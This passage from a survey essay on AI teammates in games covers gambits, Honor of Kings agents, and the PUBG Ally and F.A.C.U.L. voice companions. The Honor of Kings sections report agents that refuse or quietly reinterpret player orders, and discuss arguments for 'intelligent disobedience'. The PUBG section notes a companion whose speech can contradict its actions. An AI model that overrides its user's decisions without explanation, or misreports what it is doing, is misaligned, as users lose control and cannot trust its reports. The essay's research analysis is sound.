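Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already set out a way of designing for this problem in *Coactive Design*. They argue that designers should start from the partners' *interdependence*, meaning how each one's actions depend on the other's, rather than from what the agent can do alone.

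They compare this to a pianist playing a piece as a solo and then as a duet. The notes may be the same, but in the duet the pianist also has to listen, keep time with their partner and leave room for them. A program that has learned only to play alone lacks these abilities, and adding them later may be difficult. Nexto had this problem as a copilot in Rocket League.

Johnson and colleagues set three minimum requirements for an agent. It must be aware that its work and its partner's depend on each other, consider this when deciding what to do, and have the abilities the partnership needs. Each partner's abilities must complement the other's. If the player needs to know what the agent is carrying, the agent must be able to report it. If the player can help the agent choose a route, its navigation must be able to accept her advice.

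For Blocks World, a designer could list what each partner needs from the other:

- To avoid fetching the same block, each needs to know which colour the other has chosen.
- To avoid searching the same room twice, each needs to know what the other has seen.
- To avoid a blocked door, each needs to know where the other is heading.

An icon showing the agent's current colour and a shared map of searched rooms would meet most of these needs without taking decisions away from the agent. The agent would also have to change its choice when it learned that the player was already carrying a red block.

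The experiment didn't test this remedy. The researchers deliberately left out all support for coordination except the reports of finished tasks, so version 4 combined high autonomy with almost no information. A fifth version, with the same autonomy plus the icon and the map, would have shown whether players disliked the agent's independence or only not knowing what it was doing. A better display can solve the second problem, but it won't satisfy players who want to make the plan themselves.

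Following shared information also takes attention. One partner's icon is easy to follow, but eight bots that each report their position, plan and discoveries would add to the checking that already limits fan-out. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) argue that the free time a robot gives its operator depends on both its autonomy and its interface. For a large team, it may be better to show only conflicts, such as two bots heading for the same block.

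### Final Fantasy XII: writing the rules before the fight

The role-playing game Final Fantasy XII (2006) lets players prepare most of their orders in advance. The player usually leads three characters in battle and can give each of them a list of rules called *gambits*. Each gambit pairs a condition with an action, such as "if an ally has less than 70% health, cast a healing spell". Whenever a character is ready to act, the game goes down the list and carries out the first rule that applies. The player can override the list with a direct order at any moment, and can switch a character's gambits off.

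Gambits are a kind of plan with conditions, and the characters have what Miller calls override authority, meaning they act until the player steps in. Gambits raise fan-out by making the activity time very long. With a good list of them, the characters can get through a series of easy fights without any orders. The game can also pause while the player picks a command from the menu, so the characters lose no time while she thinks.

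The order of the rules is as important as the rules themselves. Suppose the player gives her healer this list:

1. If a conscious ally has less than 90% health, heal them.
2. If an ally is knocked out, revive them with an item.
3. Attack the nearest enemy.

Every rule is sensible. Suppose that one companion is knocked out, and that an enemy takes 20% of the fighter's health before each of the healer's turns. On every turn the fighter is at 80%, so the first rule applies and the healer restores the lost health. The game doesn't reach the second rule, and the companion stays on the ground. If the healer has 40 magic points and each spell uses 8, this goes on for five turns. On the sixth turn, the healer can't cast the spell, so the second rule applies. By then the team has fought for five turns without its third member and has no magic left.

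One correction is to swap the first two rules, so that the healer revives the companion on the first turn. But if a second enemy is standing over the companion and knocks them out again each time, the healer revives them every turn and never heals the fighter, who falls after five hits. Another correction is to keep the original order but heal only below 50%. The healer then has two turns to revive the companion, while the fighter drops to 80% and 60%, before healing takes priority again at 40%. This works better in both situations, though the healer may still waste two items on the companion if the second enemy is there.

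The agent in Electric Elves that kept delaying the same meeting had a similar fault. A gambit responds only to the present moment, so it can't detect that it has done the same thing five times without progress. A person can see this quickly and order the healer to help kill the second enemy first. The system therefore needs the player's override, but the override works only if she is watching, and she is least likely to be watching when the gambits have worked well for the past hour.

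Gambits have one advantage over the agent in version 4 of Blocks World. The player wrote the rules and can read them, so she can usually find out why the healer did something strange, even if she didn't predict it. The characters act almost entirely by themselves but aren't very opaque, which suggests that opacity comes more from missing information than from autonomy. A long list of interacting rules can also become hard to follow, however.

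### Commanding an army in ordinary language

A language model could remove the need for a fixed list of plays or conditions. A player of a strategy game might say, "Hold the bridge with the archers and send everyone else to the mine, but come back if the base is attacked", and the model would translate this into orders for 30 units. The player's sentence includes a plan, a condition and a priority, none of which had to be found in a menu. Players can direct individual AI teammates such as PUBG Ally by voice in a similar way, and the agents in Honor of Kings may decline an order.

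None of the robot and block experiments used a language model, but they suggest how well this would work. According to Olsen and Wood, when one person runs many robots, giving orders takes only a small part of the interaction time, and most of the rest is spent checking, remembering and deciding. Suppose the 5 seconds per order in the earlier example include 1 second for giving it. If speech halved that second, fan-out would rise only from 4 to 20/4.5, or about 4.4. A language model would help much more by letting one sentence cover many units, or by keeping watch and telling the player which unit needs her.

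A delay of a couple of seconds, as in the virtual-reality puzzle, should matter less here than in direct control, because the player can turn to another part of the map while she waits. A unit that works for 20 seconds after each order would lose perhaps a tenth of its time to the delay.

Misunderstandings are likely to do more harm. In Playbook, the operator and the software share a definition of each play, so its name is unambiguous. A player who says "everyone else" may or may not mean to include the workers repairing the wall. The model has to interpret such orders, and the player may not notice a mistake until the wall falls. The Blocks World results suggest that she would give fewer orders but understand less of what her units were doing. To avoid this, the game could draw the planned movements on the map before the units set off and let her correct them, as Playbook lets an operator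 inspect and change a plan.

In RoboFlag, flexibility helped participants with four robots but not with eight, perhaps because choosing among the options took too much of their time. Free-form speech is the most flexible interface, since the player can address any number of units at any level of detail. A player under pressure might therefore do better with five short, memorized commands than with free-form speech. Researchers could test this by having the same people play with hotkeys, a fixed set of named plays and free-form speech, using small and large armies. Besides counting wins, they would need to measure how long players take to notice a unit doing the wrong thing.

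## Honor of Kings: agents that decide whether to follow a player's order

In research on the mobile game Honor of Kings, each AI teammate compares the player's order with its own plan and follows whichever it expects to turn out better. A bot in capture the flag, by contrast, follows the player's orders as far as it can.

Honor of Kings is a *multiplayer online battle arena* (MOBA) game, like Dota 2. Two teams of five fight on a symmetrical map, and each player controls one hero from a pool of over 100. Three lanes with defensive turrets connect the two bases, and killing monsters in the jungle between the lanes earns a bonus. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy base. Players have to act quickly in fights, but they also have to agree on where to go next, for example whether to defend a lane or gather to fight a dragon.

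The AI teammates can be much better players than the person they accompany. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that a 2020 system from Tencent, the game's owner, won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players. But these agents learned to play on teams with other agents. Their strategy differs from that of people, who often can't tell what the agents are trying to do.

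### From a signal on the map to a command

Players coordinate by dragging a button, such as "attack", to a spot on a small map, where their teammates see a mark. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, built a system that turns each signal into a *meta-command* with three parts:

⟨*L*, *E*, *T*⟩

*L* is the location, one of 144 squares on the map. *E* is the event, or what to do there, such as attacking the dragon. *T* is the time limit, always 20 seconds because expert players finished about 80% of such moves within that time.

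The agents also propose their own meta-commands. The network that produces them learned from recorded matches of the top 1% of players. Given the situation at one moment, it had to predict where a player would be 20 seconds later and which unit they would be dealing with. Its proposals therefore resemble the plans of strong human players, and the game can show them to the player as ordinary signals.

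Once an agent has chosen a meta-command, a second network controls the hero's movements and attacks. In training, this network earned the game's usual rewards, for example for kills and damage to turrets, plus a reward for getting closer to *L*:

*r* = *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁

where *d*ₜ is the distance to *L* at step *t*. If the distance falls from 10 to 8, the reward is 2, which the researchers multiplied by a weight. With a very high weight, agents completed nearly all their commands but won far fewer matches, because some commands were bad and got them killed. The researchers chose a weight at which agents completed 82% of commands and still won about half their matches against the strongest existing agents.

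This extra reward depends only on the location. When an agent accepts a player's order, the system discards the requested event and lets the agent choose what to do at that location. A player who signals "kill the dragon" may therefore get a teammate that goes to the dragon and then chases an enemy hero.

### One order, accepted and refused

A third network, the *selector*, estimates the value of every meta-command an agent has received, including the agent's own, and picks the highest. For one period of 20 seconds, the value is

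*R* = (rewards on the way to *L*) + *β* × (rewards after arriving)

with *β* = 2, because there is little point in walking to the dragon if there is no time left to kill it. The selector also counts later periods, each discounted by a further factor *γ*:

*G* = E[*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …]

It learned these values from matches in which agents sent commands to each other.

Suppose the player signals for help with the dragon. One agent is five seconds away and another is far off in the top lane. The system's reward table gives 1 point for killing a major monster, 0.2 for the final blow on an enemy foot soldier, and −1 for dying. The example covers only the first 20 seconds, and its other numbers are invented.

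| Agent and choice | On the way | After arriving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby agent follows the order | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Nearby agent fights three soldiers where it stands | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Top-lane agent follows the order | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Top-lane agent fights five soldiers where it stands | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The nearby agent has an 80% chance of the bonus and a 10% chance of dying, so its expected score at the dragon is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points. It accepts the order, since 1.5 is more than 1.2. The top-lane agent would arrive with two seconds left, so it refuses and stays in its lane.

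The rule slightly favours refusing orders. An agent whose own plan targets its current location receives double rewards throughout, while an agent that follows an order to a distant location receives only the normal rewards on the way.

A refusal can also be hard for the player to recognize. A meta-command can't include a reason, so she sees only that the top-lane agent isn't coming. In the tests with people, one of the agents signaled its own plan every 20 seconds, but it wasn't necessarily the agent that had refused.

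### Thirty players and three kinds of teammate

Gao and colleagues tested the system with 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches as the only human on a team with four agents. The stronger players also played in teams with two or three humans. The researchers increased the agents' reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds to match skilled people, and didn't tell the players which kind of agent they were playing with.

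There were three kinds. Some agents ignored all orders and followed their own plans, some chose a command at random, and some used the selector. The opponents were always five agents of the kind that ignored orders. The table shows how often each team won:

| Teammates | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored orders | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
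| Chose at random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Used the selector | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Teams with the selector won most often in every setting. If the matches were divided evenly, each figure for a single human is based on about 100 matches. A gap of 12 or 14 points between two of these figures is only moderately strong evidence, but the order was consistent, so chance is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern.

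Some of the extra wins may have come from players following the agents' signals, rather than from the agents choosing well among the players' orders. The agents with the selector sent useful signals, and players acted on 73% to 79% of them, while the agents that ignored orders sent none.

Players rated their teammates after each match, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). The first figure in each cell is the average for the top-30% players and the second for the top-1% players:

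| | Ignored orders | Chose at random | Used the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reasonably they responded to orders | 2.3 / 2.2 | 2.7 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| Overall preference | 2.7 / 2.5 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 4.5 |

Players thought the random agents responded to orders slightly better than the agents that ignored orders, but liked the random agents far less overall. The researchers conclude that collaboration matters to players, but not as much as winning. The players may have been unusually keen to win, since they were told to win as often as they could and earned an extra $2 for each win.

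The experiment did not include an agent that always obeyed, which is the most important comparison for judging whether refusal helps. The closest evidence comes from matches between agents. Against Tencent's earlier agent, teams with the selector won 57.8% of 600 matches. Teams that always followed the command with the nearest location won 39.5%, and teams that chose at random won 18.5%. Accepting commands by a crude rule can therefore greatly reduce a team's win rate. However, these commands came from other agents, and a strong human player who gives few, well-judged orders might lose much less by having obedient teammates.

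### Training agents for the player's own goals

The selector judges an order by rewards the designers chose, mostly for things that help to win. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. A high MVP score, which rates a player's own performance, got the most votes, ahead of winning. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, have highlights such as killing two enemies in quick succession, and collect resources.

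An agent can win while frustrating all of these wishes, for example by taking every monster for itself. One way to prevent this is to add the player's rewards to the agent's:

*J* = E[*G* + *αG*ₕ]

*G* is the agent's usual total reward, *G*ₕ is the total reward for the player's four goals, and *α* sets how much the player's goals count. But players achieve many of these goals without help, so if an agent is nearby when the player has a highlight, it is rewarded for something it didn't cause. In simulations, an agent with this objective followed its partner around for the whole match. It won so rarely that the researchers left it out of the tests with people.

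They therefore trained agents on the *human gain*, which is the improvement over what the player would have achieved anyway:

Δ(*s*, *a*) = E[*G*ₕ | *s*, *a*] − *V*₀(*s*)

The first term is the player's expected reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The second, *V*₀(*s*), is what the player could expect in that situation with the original agents as teammates. Training then scores each action by

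*A*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[Δ(*s*, *a*) − Δ̄(*s*)]

where *A* is how much better the action is than average for the agent's usual rewards, and Δ̄ is the average of the positive gains available in that situation. The researchers set *α* to 2.

Suppose the player is fighting a monster and could expect 5 points with the original agents. She can expect 8 if the agent guards her (a gain of 3), 6 if it only scouts ahead (a gain of 1), and 4 if it takes the monster itself (a gain of −1). If the two helpful actions are equally likely, the average positive gain is 2. Guarding her then adds 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 to the agent's score, and taking the monster adds 2 × (−1 − 2) = −6. Even if guarding lowers the agent's usual advantage by 1 point, the total is +1, so training makes guarding more likely.

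Half of the training matches had no simulated human on the team, to preserve the agents' ability to win. The agents also don't need orders, because they adapt to how the player has been playing.

Thirty players, again half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, each played 20 matches, some with the original agents and some with the new ones:

| | Top 30%, original | Top 30%, new | Top 1%, original | Top 1%, new |
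|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| MVP score | 7.44 | 9.1 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Participation rate | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Resources | 4.98 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.28 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 4.22 |

The weaker players did better on all four personal goals with the new agents than the stronger players did with the original ones. They still lost most of their matches but enjoyed them much more. One player said that the original agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

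The percentages are consistent with about 150 matches per column, in which case the drops in win rate mean only six and eight fewer wins and could be chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 matches per agent, and some loss is likely when agents give up rewards to help the player. The ratings may exaggerate the benefit, because players read in the instructions that their teammates would help them with their individual goals. The original agents weren't trained to do that, so they may have seemed worse than they would have without the promise.

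The four goals were also the same for everyone, so a player who wants to practise defending still gets help with kills and highlights. Gao and colleagues do offer one adjustment, a threshold for how well the match must be going before the agents support the player's goals. Below it, the agents concentrate on winning. In simulations, a higher threshold led to more wins and less progress on personal goals. A game could let players set this threshold.

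### Whether a teammate may refuse

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that strict obedience limits what an AI teammate can contribute. Her model is the guide dog, which refuses to cross the road when a car is coming, even if its owner tells it to go. She describes five steps for an agent that has to judge an order:

1. It knows the lasting goal, such as keeping the person safe.
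2. It works out what the person wants now.
3. It infers the plan behind the order.
4. It checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If there is a conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

In Honor of Kings, an agent can sometimes avoid walking into an ambush or leaving a turret undefended by refusing a player's signal. The top-1% players followed only about 75% of each other's signals, and the agents followed 73% of the players' signals. A signal in this game is arguably a request between equals, so an agent that sometimes declines one is behaving like a normal teammate.

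The selector does only part of what Mirsky recommends. It compares the expected results of different commands, but it doesn't find out what the player was planning or offer her an alternative before the agent disobeys. A human teammate can explain a refusal and reconsider if the player insists. The agents followed only 61% of orders from the top-30% players, and even when they accepted an order, they kept only its location, so the player has less control than the buttons on her screen suggest. Mirsky warns that disobedience can damage trust even when it leads to a good result, if it goes against the person's intuition.

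She also recommends starting with cases where the person and the agent have exactly the same objective. The survey suggests that this often isn't true in a game. A player who calls for help with a risky double kill may know that it won't help the team win. If the agent refuses because it values only the win, it is overruling the player about what they want from the match, whereas a guide dog that disobeys is protecting its handler from a mistake.

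Two other experiments suggest that an agent's score, or its team's, isn't enough to judge how well it works with people. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people and agents pursued targets together. The agent that ignored people's intentions got the best score for itself, but its human partners did worse than with any other agent. When targets were scarce, its teams had the best combined score, so a designer who looked only at team results would have chosen it. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners. The team's final score was a worse predictor of which partners people liked than other measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were.

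Some designers have chosen to make agents obey the player. Huanqiu's *《和平精英》亮相GDC 2026* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a talk about Peacekeeper Elite, a Tencent shooter. Its designers wanted an AI teammate that follows commands, is easy to talk to and keeps the player company. They designed it for people who find online matches daunting because they lack skill or social confidence. A teammate that overrules these players could bring back some of the pressure the designers wanted to remove.

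The case for refusing a bad order is strongest when obeying it would also harm other people, such as two strangers on the team who would lose the match too. In most of these tests, all the teammates and opponents are agents, so the player's mistakes harm almost no one but herself, and there is less reason to stop her from making them.

A designer could find a middle ground between full obedience and the selector's present rule by adding a bonus to the value of every order from the player. This would work much like the tolerance in the Lunar Lander copilot. With a bonus of 0.5, an agent would follow an order worth 1.0 even if its own plan was worth 1.2, but the top-lane agent would still refuse to give up a plan worth 2.0 for an order worth 0.2. The bonus could rise if the player repeated the order, so that she could insist when it mattered to her.

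### Agents that can explain their decisions

More recent work on the game has trained language models to reason about strategy in words, which could help an agent explain a refusal. *Think in Games* (2025) describes a model that chooses what the team should do next and explains why step by step. According to TechNode's *Tencent tests new framework that trains AI models to think strategically* (2025), a fairly small model trained this way made the right strategic decision 90.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In an example reported by The Decoder, the model chose a weak tower as the best target and warned of a possible ambush.

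*What-If Analysis of Large Language Models* trains a model to predict in words how an Honor of Kings match would change after a particular action. An agent with this ability could answer an order with, "If I come to the dragon, we'll lose the top turret." The player could then withdraw the order, or insist because she thinks the dragon is worth a turret. Language can also make orders more precise. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes companions in a shooter that understand commands such as "take cover behind that tree".

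Strong AI teammates are also becoming efficient enough to run on a phone. *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to imitate a large one in the game's three-against-three mode. The chosen network needs less than half a millisecond per frame and won 40.32% of its matches against the large one. Adding a language model would take more computing power, but it would only need to run when an agent refused an order, not on every frame.

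Explaining every refusal could still distract the player during a fight. Mirsky cites research in which operators performed better and trusted the system more when they could ask for information as needed than when they received it in a fixed sequence. In Honor of Kings, an agent could show a small icon when it declines an order and explain why only if the player taps the icon.

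## PUBG Ally and Ubisoft Teammates: directing squadmates by voice

In Honor of Kings, a player can signal a place on the map and what to do there. A player in a shooter might want to say, "Bring me a scope, then watch the stairs while I heal," but no button gives that order. Game companies have begun to use language models to let computer-controlled squadmates follow such orders. KRAFTON, a South Korean publisher, opened one of these systems, PUBG Ally, to the public in June 2026.

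PUBG: Battlegrounds is a *battle royale* game, in which players land on a large map, search it for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. From 17 June to 1 July, KRAFTON ran a public test of its Ally Duo mode. According to GamesMEA's *KRAFTON unveils PUBG Ally Duo beta with AI teammate*, each player formed a team of two with Ella, a character built on the Ally technology. Players could talk to Ella about where to go, what to collect and how to fight.

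### From the microphone to the battlefield

Suppose the player says, "Find me a Beryl," the name of an assault rifle. Two of Ally's developers, Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son, described the steps that follow in an interview with NVIDIA, which supplies much of the software:

1. A speech recognition program turns the player's words into text.
2. A language model reads the text and decides what it needs to know about the match. It can call several *observation tools*, which report on Ella's own condition, the player, nearby items or the fighting. Each tool takes its facts from the game engine and returns them in plain words, such as "HP 78%, inside the safe zone."
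3. The model chooses an action and writes a reply.
4. Another program speaks the reply, while a *behaviour tree* carries out the action.

A behaviour tree is a set of prewritten rules arranged in branches, which the game checks many times a second. If the branch for coming under fire has priority over the branch for fetching things, Ella shoots back first and looks for the rifle afterwards. In KRAFTON's design, the tree handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat, so these don't have to wait for the language model.

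| | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Player | What she wants, and any limits | "Find me a Beryl, but stay close" |
| Language model | What the order means, which facts to check, which action fits, what to say | Search the nearest house and reply, "On it" |
| Behaviour tree | The route, the aim and split-second reactions | Walk around the wall and return fire |

Directing squadmates by voice is delegation, as in Playbook, but the player doesn't have to learn a menu of plays. The model can still choose only from actions that the developers have built.

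Kim and Son spent much of their effort deciding how to divide the work between the language model and the behaviour tree. Ella reacts too late in a fight if the model handles too much, and behaves like an ordinary bot that can talk if the tree does.

The developers also limited Ally to one map, Sanhok, and one mode. They sorted the game's items into those Ella can use, those the model recognizes but Ella can't use, and those that don't exist in this mode. They gave this information to a large "teacher" model, then trained Ally's much smaller model to imitate the teacher's sample responses.

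### What Ella does without an order

Events in the game can also start the process, so Ella speaks and acts without waiting for the player. In an October 2025 press release, KRAFTON said Ally could help revive teammates and make its own decisions while looting, fighting and trying to survive.

Some of this unprompted help comes from memory. Ally can keep a profile of each player from match to match, including their name, favourite weapons and preferred landing places. One playtester reported asking for a Beryl in the first match and getting help finding one in every later match without asking again. Kim and Son say that moments like this made players treat Ally as a lasting teammate.

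Memory can also turn a single request into a standing order. If the player wanted the rifle only for that match, Ella may keep spending time on it in later matches, and the player may not know why. A game could avoid this by listing the remembered preferences and letting the player delete them.

### Delay in a firefight

KRAFTON first tried larger language models that ran in data centres. Sending data over the network and computing a reply often took too long for a live match. Ally therefore uses a model with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which runs on the player's own computer.

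The model has to share the graphics card with the game. The developers stored its parameters at lower precision so that a card with 8 gigabytes of memory can run both. They also kept most of the model's input text the same from turn to turn, so the model can reuse its earlier calculations for that part and process only the new facts.

KRAFTON's press release calls the delay "extremely low", but Kim and Son gave NVIDIA no figure. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* listed slow speech recognition among the problems the beta still had to address.

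Tencent did publish a response time for F.A.C.U.L., its system of voice-directed companions in the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite. According to *F.A.C.U.L*, interpreting an order and finding the object it refers to took 613 milliseconds on average. That is faster than the one to three seconds in the virtual-reality puzzle of Zhang and colleagues, but the player also needs time to say the order. If that takes a second, an enemy running at 6 metres per second covers almost 10 metres before the companion starts to act. An enemy the player described as "the one by the door" may have moved away from the door by then.

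The paper describes delays of 100 to 800 milliseconds as acceptable for cooperative shooters, though its user study didn't compare different delays. The acceptable delay probably depends on the order. Waiting half a second hardly matters for "search the house" but may be too long for "shoot". A player can partly avoid the problem by giving orders before the fight, such as "if they rush us, fall back to the shed". The behaviour tree can then react at once if it has a rule for that condition.

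*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) summarizes an experiment in which 34 people talked with characters in a simulated role-playing game. Slow delivery of the words bothered participants more than the wait before the first word. In a fight, however, the wait before the companion moves matters most, so developers should measure it separately from the speed of the spoken reply.

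### Orders with more than one meaning

One of Tencent's examples is the order "I'll open the door, Echo 2, frag the room." Only the second half is an instruction to the companion, Echo 2, but its timing depends on the first half. If Echo 2 throws the grenade immediately, the grenade will bounce off the closed door. The system therefore has to split the sentence, work out who does what, and check that the door is open before Echo 2 throws.

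F.A.C.U.L. uses two language programs to interpret orders. A small, fast one handles simple orders, and a larger language model takes over when the small one's confidence is low. Such programs often have high confidence in wrong answers, so Tencent's researchers trained the small one on both orders it could handle and orders it couldn't.

For each order, the small program gives every possible action *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. The *entropy* of these probabilities,

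*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

is low when one action stands out and high when they are all about equally likely. With four possible actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17, while four probabilities of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39. Training rewarded the program for picking the right action when it could handle the order, and for high entropy when it couldn't. In a match, the system passes an order to the larger model whenever the small program's confidence is below a threshold.

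The researchers tested this on 2,550 orders that players had spoken in 100 sessions:

| Method | Correct interpretations | Orders left to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Small program without the extra training | 71.4% | 0 |
| Small program with the extra training | 74.9% | 0 |
| Both, without the extra training | 83.1% | 229 |
| Both, with the extra training | 88.6% | 402 |
| Larger model alone | 90.8% | 2,550 |

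The extra training improved the small program's own answers only a little. It helped more by making the program send the larger model more of the orders that the small program would have misread. The combined system performed within about two percentage points of the larger model while using it for only 16% of the orders.

This arrangement saves Tencent money because the same computers can process over three times as many orders, but the player waits slightly longer. The combined system took 470 milliseconds per order, compared with 392 for the larger model alone.

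The larger model turns an order into a short program of prepared functions, such as moving or opening a door. In one example, the player says, "Bravo2 went to the motel to ambush, and so did Bravo3." This sounds like a report, but the model treats it as an order and sends both companions to the motel to lie down and wait.

The system also has to find the object that the player means. It compares her description with the labels of objects in the game, and with their pictures if the labels aren't enough. It then considers how far away each candidate is and whether it lies in the right direction. Tencent's illustration has five candidates, and the last column adds a plain average of their scores:

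| Object | Fits the description | Distance | Direction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 |

Object 3 fits the words best but is too far away, and object 5 is the closest but in the wrong direction, so the system picks object 1. The system can weight these factors differently for different tasks. If the player wants the companion to take cover, for example, it gives the most weight to which side of the object faces the enemy.

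With both parts, F.A.C.U.L. got 87.2% of orders right. Players gave about 25 orders per session, so about three went wrong. The accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally, but walking to the wrong truck is much less serious than throwing a grenade into the wrong room. A companion could ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo, much as Electric Elves asked its users only when the answer was worth the delay.

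### When the player and Ella disagree about the facts

The website All Things How described several errors Ella made during the beta. Ella marked an enemy more than 200 metres away through trees, but a moment later said there were no enemies when some were clearly visible. Ella also said a care package, a crate of valuable equipment, was gone when it was still there, and didn't shoot when an enemy opened fire at point-blank range. This single account doesn't show how often such errors happened.

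The errors are surprising because Kim and Son trained the model to rely only on the observation tools for facts about the match, and to check again instead of relying on earlier readings. This training should prevent the model from making up facts, but the model can still call the wrong tool or none at all. A tool may also omit an enemy that the player can see. The training could then make things worse, because the model would rely on the tool's output and contradict the player.

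Ella's failure to shoot probably has a different cause. The behaviour tree controls returning fire, so a better language model might not have helped.

Evidence from another game also suggests that access to the facts isn't enough to make a model's statements accurate. Luo and colleagues describe a conversational coach that guides players through a series of competitive matches. When a language model used tools to look up the state of the game, all of its statements matched the facts in only 26.5% of 200 recorded sessions. When the developers let fixed rules handle everything that depended on the state of the game, the figure rose to 83.5%. The coach also began replying after 1.5 seconds instead of 6.1. Ally's model and tools are different, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but they are a good reason to let ordinary code do as much of the fact-checking as possible.

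Players sometimes try to fill the gaps themselves. In a Minecraft study that Luo and colleagues summarize, 28 people played for half an hour with two characters controlled by GPT-4. Some told the characters about things the characters couldn't perceive. Only a quarter finished the whole quest. Minecraft leaves time for such explanations, but a player under fire is more likely to stop giving orders and do the job herself.

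A player's order can also be based on outdated information. She may say "go and get the care package" after another team has emptied it. The agents in Honor of Kings would refuse such an order without saying why, but a companion that can talk could tell her what it sees, so that she can correct either the companion or herself.

### Knowing whether an order still applies

A player who presses a button to hand over a whole car knows when control changes, but a spoken order has no such clear beginning or end. Suppose the player tells Ella, "Stay by the window," and an enemy then shoots at Ella. The behaviour tree sensibly moves Ella behind a wall, but the player can't tell whether Ella will go back to the window, stay behind the wall or start following the player again.

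The reply may even be misleading, because the language model produces the words and the behaviour tree produces the movements. Ella could say "holding here" while running for cover. Lee Kang-wook, KRAFTON's chief AI officer, told Inven Global that keeping speech and action consistent was the hardest technical problem. The developers checked automatically for mismatches before testing new versions on players.

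F.A.C.U.L.'s companions answer with phrases such as "Copy that", and can report that they have reached their destination. A player who hears "Copy that" knows that the system heard something, but not whether it understood her. "Moving behind the red truck" takes only slightly longer and would let her notice a mistake while she can still correct it. When a companion interrupts an order, a small icon might be better than speech, because the player may be listening for footsteps. The icon could show the current order and whether the companion is following it, has paused it or has dropped it.

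### How players responded

Before the beta, KRAFTON rented whole internet cafes and had over 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally, which it kept improving as the results came in. Its staff had designed a score to rate teammates, based on measurements of speech and action, but the testers ranked the versions very differently than the score predicted. KRAFTON then adjusted the score to match the players' preferences. Similarly, in the Hanabi study described earlier, the team's points poorly predicted which partners people liked.

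The system paper on PUBG Ally, which Luo and colleagues summarize, reports a survey of people the company had confirmed as players from its records. Those who would recommend Ally outnumbered those who wouldn't by 25.1 percentage points. If a fifth of respondents were neutral, for example, about 53% would have been positive and 27% negative. This is a reasonably good result for an experimental feature, but it comes from the company that made Ally, and people who disliked Ally may have been less likely to answer.

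The press was less enthusiastic. TechRadar's writer was "not impressed so far", according to the headline of *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs*. All Things How found Ella flat compared with a real squad because Ella would only talk about the match. This may be a drawback of KRAFTON's decision to narrow the model's scope to make it more reliable. Players who want company, like some of the Rocket League players, would probably notice it more than those who want practical help, such as getting a rifle.

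None of this shows whether players cooperate better with Ally than with an ordinary bot, or whether they would still use it after the novelty wears off. Luo and colleagues say both questions need controlled studies.

In its test of F.A.C.U.L., Tencent asked 24 people to compare the voice-directed companions with random human teammates, companions controlled from a command wheel, and playing alone. The voice-directed companions and the human teammates were the most popular for enjoyment and for help with winning. For casual play, most people chose the voice-directed companions. The command wheel came last on most questions.

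This suggests that speech adds something to the same kind of companion. But all the participants had used F.A.C.U.L. before and played the game often, so they may have liked it more than the average player would. They only stated which mode they preferred, and the study doesn't report whether they won more often with it.

Letting players phrase things freely can also have drawbacks. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, 130 people talked to characters in a game about a campus festival. Some typed whatever they liked and received replies from a language model, while others chose from prepared lines. Those who typed freely felt more autonomous, but they also found the game more mentally demanding, harder to use and less trustworthy. The two groups rated the overall experience about equally. The game was about conversation, and the extra mental effort would probably matter more in combat.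 A shooter could therefore keep a few quick buttons for urgent orders and use speech for the rest.

### Ubisoft's Teammates

Ubisoft (2025) presented Teammates, a short prototype, on 21 November 2025 as its first playable research project using generative AI. The player and two AI squadmates, Pablo and Sofia, enter an enemy base to rescue five members of a resistance group. According to Console PC Gaming's *Ubisoft reveals Teammates, an AI experiment that gives NPCs voices and agency*, players can tell the squadmates where to go and whom to shoot.

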